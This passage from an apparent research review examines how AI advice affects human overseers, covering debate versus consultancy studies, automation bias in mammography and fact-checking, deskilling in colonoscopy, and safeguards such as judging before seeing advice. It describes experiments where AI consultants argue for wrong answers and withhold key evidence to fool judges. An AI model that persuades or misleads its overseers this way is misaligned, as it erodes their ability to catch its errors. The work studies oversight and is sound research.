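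Judges in the early tests could skim the story. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) withheld it, so judges saw only the experts' arguments and the verified quotations the experts chose to reveal. Most of the experts came from a university debating team, but some sessions used GPT-4 instead. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions with AI experts and trained human judges.

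Two later studies tested judges on real-world facts. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge claims about the disease. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used less familiar scientific and technological topics and divided 507 participants among five conditions. In all four studies, the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

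| Study | Experts | After debate | After consultancy | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Skilled people | 84% | 74% | about 50% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | about 50% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70% | 60% | 63% and 61% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 49% | 41% and 51% |

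(Where the last column has two figures, they are initial accuracy in the debate group and in the consultancy group. The "about 50%" is an estimate, because judges began with almost no idea of the answer.)

Debate did better than consultancy in four of the five comparisons, but the evidence from Carro and colleagues is weaker than it looks. Accuracy in their debate group rose significantly, from 41% to 58% (p = 0.028), but that group happened to start below chance and so had more room to improve. The percentages imply about 92 people, and with so few, a final score of 58% isn't clearly better than guessing. Judges in the study by Khan and colleagues did far better with a weaker model, probably in part because they could rely on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues caution that without such evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is correct.

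In the study by Khan and colleagues, judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read a finished transcript, so questioning did not seem to explain why debate worked.

Debate also helped on harder questions, at least when the judges were AI models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that, compared with a single consultant, debate raised accuracy by nine percentage points on both easy questions (from 73.5% to 82.5%) and hard ones (from 56.7% to 65.7%). When the judge saw two separate consultants, one for each answer, accuracy on the hard questions was 62.0%. More than half of the gain on those questions therefore came from hearing both sides, even without replies between them.

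### More persuasive consultants

A more skilled consultant can be worse for the judge. Michael and colleagues found that skilled people arguing for a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 13% of the time. GPT-4 lied so badly that judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). In about half of the judges' mistakes with human consultants, a dishonest consultant had withheld the key evidence.

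Khan and colleagues tested persuasiveness more directly by having models write several versions of each argument and using another model to pick the most convincing. As consultants became more persuasive, the judge became less accurate, because the selection improved arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones. As debaters became more persuasive, the judge became more accurate. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, so the test doesn't show that people would respond the same way. In a study by Michael and colleagues, human judges were less accurate with skilled human consultants than with GPT-4 as the consultant. This is consistent with Khan and colleagues' consultancy result, but the difference was not significant. Training a model to win human approval might also make its wrong answers more persuasive.

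### How often the model should be wrong

Researchers have good reason to make the consultant wrong half the time, because a judge who accepts every answer then scores 50%, and the test gives as much data on wrong answers as on right ones. Michael and colleagues describe this setup as a deliberate worst case and acknowledge that a real model may be right more often.

Choosing the consultant's side at random also means that wrong advice isn't concentrated on harder cases, as a real model's errors tend to be. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, judges' first answers were about equally accurate whether the consultant went on to argue for the right side (62%) or the wrong one (61%). After the conversation, accuracy was 84% when the consultant had argued for the right side and 37% when it had argued for the wrong one. The advice therefore caused almost all of that gap. When a consultant argued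 against a correct first answer, judges abandoned it about half the time.

The table uses these figures to estimate what would happen with a more reliable consultant. It assumes that judges respond to right and wrong arguments as they did in the experiment, and that debate remains 70% accurate.

| Consultant wrong | Judge questions the consultant | Judge hears a debate | Judge accepts every answer |
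|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 61% | 70% | 50% |
| 30% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 10% | 79% | 70% | 90% |
| 5% | 82% | 70% | 95% |

With a consultant that is wrong half the time, debate is clearly the best choice. With one that is wrong 10% of the time, debate has the lowest average accuracy and blind acceptance the highest, so an organisation that chose its oversight method by average accuracy would accept every answer unchecked. But debate would still let judges reject about 70% of the wrong answers, compared with 37% for questioning and none for blind acceptance.

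People would probably respond differently to a model they knew to be reliable. With equal stakes, the threshold $\beta^*$ for objecting rises from 1 when the model is wrong half the time to 9 when it is wrong 10% of the time. So even a rational overseer would catch a smaller share of a reliable model's errors, and one who had also stopped checking carefully would catch an even smaller share. A test in which the consultant is wrong half the time doesn't show this effect, because judges have no reason to defer.

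None of these studies compared different error rates, so none measured how much deference grows as a model errs less. In Recchia's first experiment, where the model was wrong a quarter of the time, participants ended up right on 37.5% of the questions it got wrong. The figure for the COVID-19 claims was almost the same, at 37%, but the people and questions were too different for the match to mean much. A better test would show several groups the same wrong answers and vary the number of right answers around them. Zheng and colleagues did something similar with the error rate of mammography prompts, and radiologists' performance changed. Such a test needs many more judgements at realistic error rates. Observing reactions to 100 wrong answers takes 2,000 judgements if the model is wrong 5% of the time, but only 200 if it is wrong half the time.

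A consultant assigned to defend a wrong answer also behaves differently from a model that has made a mistake. It may argue badly, as GPT-4 did, and so reveal that its answer is wrong. But it also has a reason to hide evidence that an honest but mistaken model would reveal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoids forcing the consultant to argue for falsehoods, so that debate doesn't win merely because the consultant was put at a disadvantage.

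Recchia and colleagues used open consultancy, in which the model chooses its own answer, in both of their experiments. When they published, they knew of no test in which human judges had done better with another oversight method than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model. The studies by Rahman and by Carro don't make this comparison, because the researchers in both told the consultant which side to take.

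Debate experiments also hide which answer the model itself would give. Outside the laboratory, overseers may know that answer or be able to guess it. For example, someone judging whether a highly capable model is safe can easily guess what the model would answer. Recchia and colleagues worry that knowing or guessing the model's answer could by itself bias overseers towards the model's side before any debate begins.

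## Why the losses gather on hard cases

Researchers have defined "hard" differently in these experiments. A few sorted cases by how often unaided people fail on them, but most sorted them by whether the aid was wrong. The table compares the main experiments on the cases where an aid seemed most likely to do harm, or where a flaw was hardest to find.

| Study | Cases | Unaided control | Correct unaided | Correct aided | Result |
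|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Povyakalo and colleagues, six best readers | Cancers that about half or more of unaided readers missed | Same readers | 40% | 26% | Harm concentrated on hard cases |
| Alberdi and colleagues, 2004 | Cancers the software left unmarked | Separate group, not randomised | 46% | 21% | Harm |
| Taib and colleagues | Cancers the AI missed | Same readers, six weeks earlier | 71% | 39% | Harm |
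| Morey and colleagues | Patients on whom the AI was most misleading | Display without AI | Good | Far worse | Harm on cases easy for people |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Films with a wrong suggestion | None | Unknown | 20–46% | Dependence |
| Solomon and colleagues | X-rays the AI misdiagnosed | Condition without AI | 24% | 27% | Dependence, no detectable harm |
| Saunders and colleagues | Summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw | Separate group | 27% | 45% | Help |
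| Tufano and colleagues | Bugs missing from the AI review | Reviews without AI | Unknown | Unknown | Indirect sign of harm |
| Jain and colleagues, verdicts with reasoning | Uncertain sentences the AI misjudged | Separate group | 61.5% | about 45% | Harm |
| Xu and colleagues | Uncertain items the AI got wrong | Separate group | 19% | 25% | No detectable harm |
| Shi and colleagues, candidate answers | Items the AI got wrong (majority votes) | Separate study | 37% | 21% | Probable harm |
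| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | Claims on which the AI argued for the wrong side | Same people beforehand | 61% | 37% | Harm |

Only Povyakalo and colleagues sorted cases by human difficulty and found a loss concentrated on the hard ones. The other experiments that found harm show only that people do worse where the aid fails, and some of their largest losses came on cases that people handled well alone. In the COVID-19 experiment, the AI gave wrong advice on claims that were no harder than the rest, and accuracy still dropped by 24 points.

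We can also express the losses in the table as shares of people's unaided successes. On the cancers the AI missed, readers lost 45% of the detections they would have made alone. The losses were 54% for the unmarked cancers in 2004, 44% for Shi's candidate answers, 39% for the COVID-19 claims, 36% for the six best readers and 27% for the fact-checkers. These shares don't clearly rise with difficulty, though the six experiments differ so much that we could easily miss a trend. If the share is roughly constant, a wrong aid lowers accuracy by the most percentage points where people do best unaided.

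Losses can still gather on hard cases, because aids are wrong more often there. Suppose people adopt the aid's answer in 40% of disagreements, on easy and hard cases alike. For a choice between two options, the break-even formulas then reduce to

$$\text{change in accuracy} = 0.4\,(u - m)$$

where $u$ is people's own error rate and $m$ is the aid's. If people fail on 5% of easy cases and the aid on 2%, accuracy rises by 1.2 points. If people fail on 50% of hard cases and the aid on 60%, it falls by 4. People in this example are no more gullible on hard cases, and the aid does harm there only because its errors have outrun theirs.

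Older mammography software comes close to this pattern. The medical publication Patient Care reports that, for masses the software marked, radiologists detected 82.7% without its help and 83.1% with it. For masses it left unmarked, detection fell from 37.4% without the software to 30.1% with it. The unmarked masses were already harder for radiologists to detect, and the software widened the gap in detection rates from about 45 points to 53, almost entirely because radiologists missed more of the unmarked masses.

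The only psychological assumption in this arithmetic is that people sometimes follow advice. It doesn't explain why they follow wrong advice, or show whether they do so more readily when a case is hard.

### Deferring when unsure

Deferring to an aid makes sense when it is more likely than you to be right on the case in front of you. But people seldom know how reliable an aid is on a particular case, and may go by its average accuracy. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the checker was right on 87.7% of all sentences but only 60.5% of the uncertain ones, where individual unaided raters were right on 67.3%. A rater who knew only the 87.7% and 67.3% figures would defer on every uncertain sentence, and so score 60.5% on them.

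But the losses can't be due only to overseers not knowing where the aid is unreliable. Some of those raters saw that the checker's confidence was low, and its verdicts still made them less accurate on the sentences it misjudged.

People seem to accept more advice when a task is harder. In *Guided By AI* (Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley, 2024), 500 online participants searched a map of 2,000 social media posts for signs of an epidemic. About 36% of the posts concerned illness in the easy version and about 9% in the hard one. Participants with AI suggestions accepted more of them in the hard version, although the suggestions were less accurate there. Showing the AI's confidence, or the keyword behind a suggestion, did not measurably change how many they accepted.

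Ha and colleagues call this overreliance, but accepting the suggestions may have been sensible. Suppose 70% of suggestions were relevant in the easy version and 30% in the hard one. A suggestion would then be about twice as likely as a random post to be relevant in the easy version, and over three times as likely in the hard one, so the AI would be more useful in the hard version despite being less accurate.

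Uncertainty also affects where harm can occur, since people can lose only the answers they would have got right. Suppose people who are wrong on a fraction $u$ of cases when working alone also give in to wrong advice at rate $u$. When the aid is wrong, their accuracy then falls by $u(1-u)$. That is 9 percentage points if they fail on 10% of cases, 25 points if they fail on half, and 9 points again if they fail on 90%. The loss is therefore largest on cases that divide people and smaller on those that almost everyone gets wrong.

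This explanation fits the UK screening trial, where the estimated loss was large for cancers that half the readers missed. It also fits the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, in which almost all the flags that radiologists wrongly withdrew were on films they had found only mildly suspicious. The nurses' results are a problem for it, because nurses given misleading predictions did worst on patients whom nurses without AI had assessed easily, and they should have been surest about those patients.

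### The cost of checking

People may also follow an aid because checking it is tedious. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this with mazes, because larger mazes take more work to solve but no more knowledge. Participants chose which of four exits a maze led to, with a suggestion from a simulated AI. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. The AI was right on 80% of them at every size, so any change in behaviour came from the work involved.

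In the first experiment, with 340 people, half saw only the AI's suggested exit and half also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. People who saw only the exit accepted wrong suggestions more often on medium mazes than on small ones. Highlighting the route made no clear difference on small or medium mazes, but on the largest mazes it led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions and raised overall accuracy.

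Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by comparing the effort of solving a maze with the effort of checking a suggested route. Following a highlighted route takes almost as much effort as solving a small maze, but much less than solving a large one. Their other experiments support this account. A written route ("left, up, right" and so on) was no better than no explanation, presumably because following it through the maze was as tedious as solving it. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw that version.

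In a further experiment on the largest mazes, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer, and accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. Since the AI was wrong on about a quarter of these mazes, perfect checking was worth at most about 12 cents a maze at the higher rate and a quarter of a cent at the lower. At the basic pay of $4 for 20 minutes, people would earn those amounts in about 37 seconds and less than one second, respectively.

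These experiments measure dependence but don't measure harm, because nobody solved the test mazes without AI. People accepted more wrong suggestions as the mazes grew, but they might also have chosen more wrong exits on their own. An aid does harm in this way only if it replaces work that would have succeeded. That is most likely on cases that are laborious but solvable, where an unaided person would have had no easier alternative to doing the work.

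Bonuses did not solve the problem in the fact-checking study or in the GPT-4 experiment by Recchia and colleagues. Extra effort only protects people if it is likely to expose the error. Finding a break in a maze wall settles whether an answer is right, but searching for evidence may turn up more support for the wrong answer.

### Attention drawn to the marks

When a prompt directs people to one place, they may have less time to search elsewhere. They might notice a conspicuous tumour anyway, but they have to search for a faint one. If this explanation is right, people will miss more of the subtle, unmarked flaws, even when they are confident and motivated.

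The mammography results best fit the explanation that people search less carefully where the AI has marked nothing. In the 2004 experiment, readers' performance fell more on unmarked cancers than on marked ones, and in the trial, readers reported unmarked features less often when they could see prompts elsewhere. The code reviewers studied by Tufano and colleagues mostly commented on places the AI had already pointed to, and as a group they covered fewer lines than reviewers working without AI.

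The same shift of attention can improve detection. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes an eye-tracking study in which AI led radiologists to focus more on suspicious areas and detect cancer more accurately. Whether looking where an aid points helps or hurts depends on how often the flaw is there.

The evidence from eye movements is weaker for films where the AI missed the cancer. Readers in the study by Taib and colleagues looked only slightly less at those films, although they missed far more of the cancers. AuntMinnie reports that they spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more prompts and 25 seconds on those with none. Prompts may have held their attention, but films with many prompts may also have had more to examine.

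Attention can't explain every loss in the table. A person judging a single claim about COVID-19 and a fact-checker reading one sentence have no unmarked region to neglect. Attention also doesn't explain why the best readers in the UK trial reported fewer of the features that the software had correctly marked. In those cases, people probably saw the relevant evidence and judged it differently.

### When failures are rare

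People who search for something rare often miss it. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when 1% did. This low-prevalence effect also appears in trained radiologists and airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and has proved difficult to reduce.

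It's tempting to conclude that people stop looking. But someone who searches just as carefully should still demand stronger evidence when targets are rare. In the simplest signal detection model, the best threshold gives a miss rate of

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{2} - \frac{\ln \beta^*}{d'}\right)$$

When half the displays contain a target and the stakes are equal, $\beta^*$ is 1, and a miss rate of 7% implies a d′ of about 2.95, assuming false alarms are as common as misses. At 1% prevalence, $\beta^*$ is 99 and the miss rate rises to 53%, with no loss of attention. Wolfe's participants missed fewer targets than that, but the calculation shows that a large rise in misses can come solely from greater reluctance to report a target.

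Inattention also plays a part. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches in which 10% or 50% of displays contained a target, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. This matters for oversight because an overseer who is attentive but reluctant to flag cases can lower their threshold when the stakes rise, but a lower threshold won't help one who isn't paying attention.

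A good assistant creates this problem by making the remaining flaws rare. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are flawed, and the assistant flags 18 of them with no false alarms. An overseer who reads the other 82 outputs is looking for just 2 flawed ones, or 2.4% of the total they read. If the assistant caught 99% of flaws, that figure would fall to 0.25%. The remaining flaws are also likely to be subtle.

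Research on automation has a corresponding idea, complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely because it has been reliable, particularly when they have other work to do. The 2004 mammography experiment supports this, since some readers did not notice that the software had become less reliable. But complacency should also make people search unprompted areas less well when prompts are more accurate, and Zheng and colleagues found the reverse.

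The failures in the table were common, so rare failures cannot have caused most of the harm there. In everyday use, where errors are scarce and people have stopped expecting them, complacency could make the harm worse than in these experiments. The Swedish screening trial tested AI under such conditions and found no sign of this effect, but could not rule it out.

### Loss of skill

Regular use of an aid might also make people worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to point out growths on screen. From then on, the AI was on or off depending on the date,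 so the same endoscopists worked both with and without it.

The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI assistance. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones (p = 0.0089). The 19 endoscopists averaged nearly 28 years' experience, so the result does not come from beginners who had never learned the task.

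This was an observational study, and the patient population changed along with the technology. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex, but they could not adjust for differences they had not recorded. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, as one would expect from regression to the mean.

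A further detail makes me less sure that lost skill explains the fall.

Even with the AI switched on, endoscopists in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, a lower rate than before, when they worked without it. Since AI usually raises detection, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per colonoscopy barely changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after. If endoscopists did miss more, the additional misses were probably smaller or less dangerous growths.

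A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted colonoscopies with at least one polyp (a growth) of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
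|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced endoscopists while they were using AI was statistically significant. Both studies may be right. The Norwegians had stopped using AI by the final phase, while the Poles still used it on other days, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any effect might fade once endoscopists stop using AI. That would point to a change in habits more than a loss of ability. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 mm, which could include many of those the Polish endoscopists missed.

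Loss of skill can't explain the harm in the table, because most of those experiments lasted hours or weeks. In the fact-checking study, unaided raters improved between waves, although many had worked with AI help in between. But loss of skill could distort future experiments. In the second Polish period, AI appears to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but it appears to lower detection when compared with the rate before AI was introduced. If using an aid does weaken people's unaided work, a control group of regular users will make the aid look better than it is.

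### How teams compare with the better partner

The wider research on people working with AI rarely separates hard cases from easy ones, but it does show when teams tend to succeed. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23).

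The second result is not harm in the sense used here. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with AI, while the AI alone scored 73%. Assistance improved people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, even though the team did worse than the AI alone. Using the better of two measured scores as the standard also sets it slightly too high when the scores are close, because chance partly determines which is higher.

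When people were better than the AI at a task, teams did better than either alone (g = 0.46). In the same experiment on bird photographs, for example, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%. When the AI was better, teams did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. That would make hard cases riskier in two ways, because people are more likely to need advice on them and less able to evaluate it.

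*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer analysis in which AI agents collected results from 420 papers on generative AI, gives that pattern less support. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). But people gained much more from AI when it was stronger than they were, and the newer studies show no comparable gain where people were stronger. The second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, and the researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage.

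A human-AI team can outperform both the human and the AI overall but still do worse than the human alone on some cases. On the uncertain sentences, fact-checkers who saw the AI checker's verdicts and reasoning scored slightly higher than unaided raters and well above the AI, even though they did worse than unaided raters where the AI was wrong.

### Hard cases on which aids help

AI assistance sometimes helps most on hard cases, where people make the most errors. Sánchez reviews a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. The gain came mostly from adenomas under 10 mm, which are presumably easier to overlook than larger ones, and did not depend on the adenomas' shape or location.

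But small size is only one reason a lesion can be hard to detect. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, an observational study of 17,604 colonoscopies, also found that AI mainly helped endoscopists detect tiny adenomas. AI had no significant effect on the detection of sessile serrated lesions, which are often flat and hard to see. Endoscopists found these in 0.52% of colonoscopies with AI and 0.63% without it.

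Whether critiques of summaries help more with deliberately hidden flaws or with ordinary ones depends on how the help is measured. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, critiques led labellers to find two thirds more of the hidden flaws and less than 50% more of the flaws in ordinary summaries. In percentage points, the gain was larger on the ordinary summaries (24 against 18). Critiques still helped substantially with the hidden flaws, which is strong evidence against any general rule that aids make overseers worse on hard cases.

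These gains are averages over hard cases, so they can include losses on cases where the aid is wrong. To measure those losses separately, researchers would need to sort cases by human difficulty and by whether the aid was right, then compare aided and unaided people in each of the four groups. If people defer to the aid more when they are unsure, wrong advice should turn a larger share of their correct answers into wrong ones on hard cases than on easy ones. If the aid's error rate fully explains the losses, that share should be about the same for both.

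## Ways to protect the overseer's own judgement

A wrong suggestion may do less harm if overseers have already made up their minds, have something to compare it with, or never see it. Researchers have tested all three approaches. We can't tell from average results whether any of them works, because people who learn to doubt wrong advice may also start rejecting good advice.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

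In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make people think before they follow advice. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. In some conditions, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In others, participants had to do one of three things, depending on the condition: give their own answer first, which they could revise after seeing the suggestion; wait 30 seconds for the suggestion; or click to see it.

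| Chose the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI right (estimated from the other rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing steps undid nearly half of the harm from wrong suggestions. They also seem to have lowered performance by about five points when the AI was right, so the average hardly changed. By the break-even formula, this AI starts to do harm at an error rate of about 55% with the steps, up from about 44% without them. But on the cases the AI got wrong, participants given a forcing step still did much worse than people with no AI. The three steps didn't differ significantly, so there is no evidence here that answering first works better than a short wait. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which could make such steps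 hard to keep in use.

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) tested having people judge mammograms before seeing the computer's prompts. Twenty students searched real films, a tenth of which contained a cancer copied in from another film. In one session, the prompts appeared with the film. In the other, students answered, then saw the prompts and answered again. Judging first cut misses from 29% to 21% without raising false alarms.

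The gain came from cancers where the software had marked the wrong place. Results did not change significantly on cancers it had left unmarked, the kind that had caused the most trouble in the 2004 experiment with breast-screening readers. Students' misses on correctly marked cancers rose from 6% to 11%, so they began to ignore some good advice.

Even the gain on misplaced prompts may partly overstate how many more cancers students found, because they reported only whether a film contained a cancer, not where. A student who first calls a film clear, then sees a prompt on healthy tissue and switches to "cancer", scores a hit without having found the cancer. Kunar thinks students probably trusted that the software had spotted something they had missed. Their second answers took about half a second on average, which leaves little time for a fresh search.

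Making the prompts optional worked less well. In a separate experiment, students chose to see them on only 34% of films. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when prompts appeared automatically, though their false alarms fell from 30% to 17%.

Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, hid the software's findings more thoroughly. AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes how 31 students looked for a letter T in mammogram-like images and saw the software's assessment of a region only after clicking on it. When a tenth of the images contained a target, this gave a small but significant benefit, and the software's misses did not affect the students' performance. Readers can't be reassured by an absence of marks if they haven't seen whether there are any. However, software that shows its findings only after a click can't point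 out a place the reader has overlooked, which was the original purpose of prompts.

Another drawback of judging first is that people may search less carefully if they know help is coming. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) tested this with non-experts in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* According to Kunar, their eye tracking showed that people covered less of the image on the first search when prompts would follow than when they wouldn't. An organisation could counter this by recording the first judgement and scoring it separately, so that it isn't just a formality.

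### Examples to compare with the suggestion

The chest X-ray study by Solomon and colleagues mainly tested a method called two-factor retrieval. The physician sees the AI's diagnosis along with four other X-rays that physicians have confirmed as examples of that diagnosis. If the patient's X-ray looks nothing like the examples, the physician has reason to doubt the AI.

| Physicians correct | AI right | AI wrong |
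|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis and a map of the regions behind it | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% |

The examples made no difference where the AI was wrong. Where it was right, accuracy was five points higher with the examples than with the diagnosis alone, but each figure has a standard error of about six points, so the difference could easily be chance. The AI was right on two thirds of the images, so overall accuracy was about 55% with the examples, compared with 52% with the diagnosis alone. Solomon and colleagues give the overall figure for the examples as 70%, but that is roughly the accuracy on the images the AI got right.

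They also report that, among answers physicians gave with low confidence, about 30% were correct with the examples and 15% with the diagnosis alone. But physicians rated their confidence after seeing the aid, so the examples may have changed which answers they felt unsure about. The two percentages may therefore describe different sets of images, and the difference may not mean that the examples helped on hard cases.

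This method may help little when the AI is wrong, because all four examples illustrate the AI's diagnosis. They can help a physician reject that diagnosis but don't indicate the right one. Examples of several competing diagnoses might help more. The fact-checkers who saw quoted evidence without a verdict could consider other conclusions, since a quotation can support one the AI didn't draw.

### Saying only that the AI has passed

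A system that sends uncertain cases to people could hide the AI's answer and say only that the AI has deferred. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) asked 198 online participants whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. An AI was unsure about all 80 photographs, and the researchers chose them so that its best guess was right on half. Each participant saw 20 with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with its prediction, and 20 with both.

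Accuracy was 58.4% with no message and 61.9% with the note alone (p < 0.001). On photographs the AI had misjudged, people did no better than guessing, and they did worse (41.9%) when they saw only its prediction. Hiding the prediction therefore prevented harm, but the benefit of the note seems to have come mostly from photographs on which the AI's hidden prediction was right. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the note made people concentrate harder. If so, concentrating harder helped with the easier photographs but did little for those that were hard for both people and the AI.

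If the AI's predictions are hidden, people can't benefit from the correct ones. On these photographs, showing a correct prediction raised accuracy by about 5 points and showing a wrong one lowered it by about 9, so hiding both was the better choice.

A deferral note can do harm when the AI withholds only part of its answer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 259 hospital clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, first three patients without AI and then six with it. A patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and the AI scored each condition separately. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians saw every score. For the rest, the words "the model defers to you" replaced every wrong score and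 a few correct ones. The researchers knew the true diagnoses, so they could withhold the AI's errors more reliably than any real system could.

| Conditions on which the AI was wrong or deferred | No AI | Score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

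Withholding the wrong scores eliminated the extra unneeded treatments. But clinicians still left out as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong scores, and significantly more than without AI. Before starting, they had to tick a box confirming that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some clinicians still took a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the visible scores drew their attention to the other conditions. Either effect would resemble what happened to mammogram readers when a cancer had no prompt.

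On average, clinicians seem to have judged the withheld conditions less well. Greater reluctance to treat can't fully explain the results, because it should also have reduced unneeded treatments below the level without AI. However, the confidence intervals are wide, and everyone worked without AI first, so tiredness may have contributed. Among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, the rate of omitted treatments was 2 percentage points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points among the rest. The study was too small to test this difference, but the pattern suggests that training might help.

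### Keeping the two judgements separate

All these remedies leave the overseer to decide what to do with the AI's advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined a procedure in which nobody receives advice. A person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Using ten existing datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, the researchers worked out how this procedure would have performed and compared it with people who saw the AI's advice.

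On average, the procedure was 4.5 points more accurate than advice. But when the AI was wrong, the procedure was 11.9 points less accurate than advice and 17.2 points less accurate than unaided people. When people had answered correctly and then received wrong advice, they kept their answer 80% of the time. The tiebreaker, with no earlier answer to defend, sided against a wrong AI only 47% of the time.

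The arithmetic of the procedure explains the loss. Suppose the decision has two options, each person has a chance $p$ of getting a case right, and people err independently. When the AI is right, the final answer is wrong only if both people are wrong. When the AI is wrong, the final answer is right only if both people are right. So

$$\text{AI right: } 1-(1-p)^2 = p + p(1-p), \qquad \text{AI wrong: } p^2 = p - p(1-p)$$

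Compared with one unaided person, the procedure gains $p(1-p)$ when the AI is right and loses the same amount when it is wrong, up to a maximum of 25 points on cases that half of people get right. It therefore helps only where the AI is right more than half the time. The observed gain of 15.9 points and loss of 17.2 points are close to equal, as the formula predicts. Average accuracy rose because the AI was right 77% of the time across the datasets. On hard cases where the AI is usually wrong, the procedure would do worse than a single unaided overseer.

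The procedure also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues combined answers that people had given without AI, so nobody in these datasets worked under the procedure. Overseers who know that an AI is checking the same case might put in less effort.

An organisation that is mainly worried about missed flaws could keep the two judgements separate and block an output if either the overseer or the assistant objects. Then the assistant can't talk the overseer out of a correct objection. If the overseer catches 40% of subtle flaws, the assistant catches 30% and their errors are independent, together they catch 58%. However, this rule also blocks more sound outputs. If the overseer wrongly objects to 10% of them and the assistant to 16%, it would block about 24%.

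### Paying for vigilance

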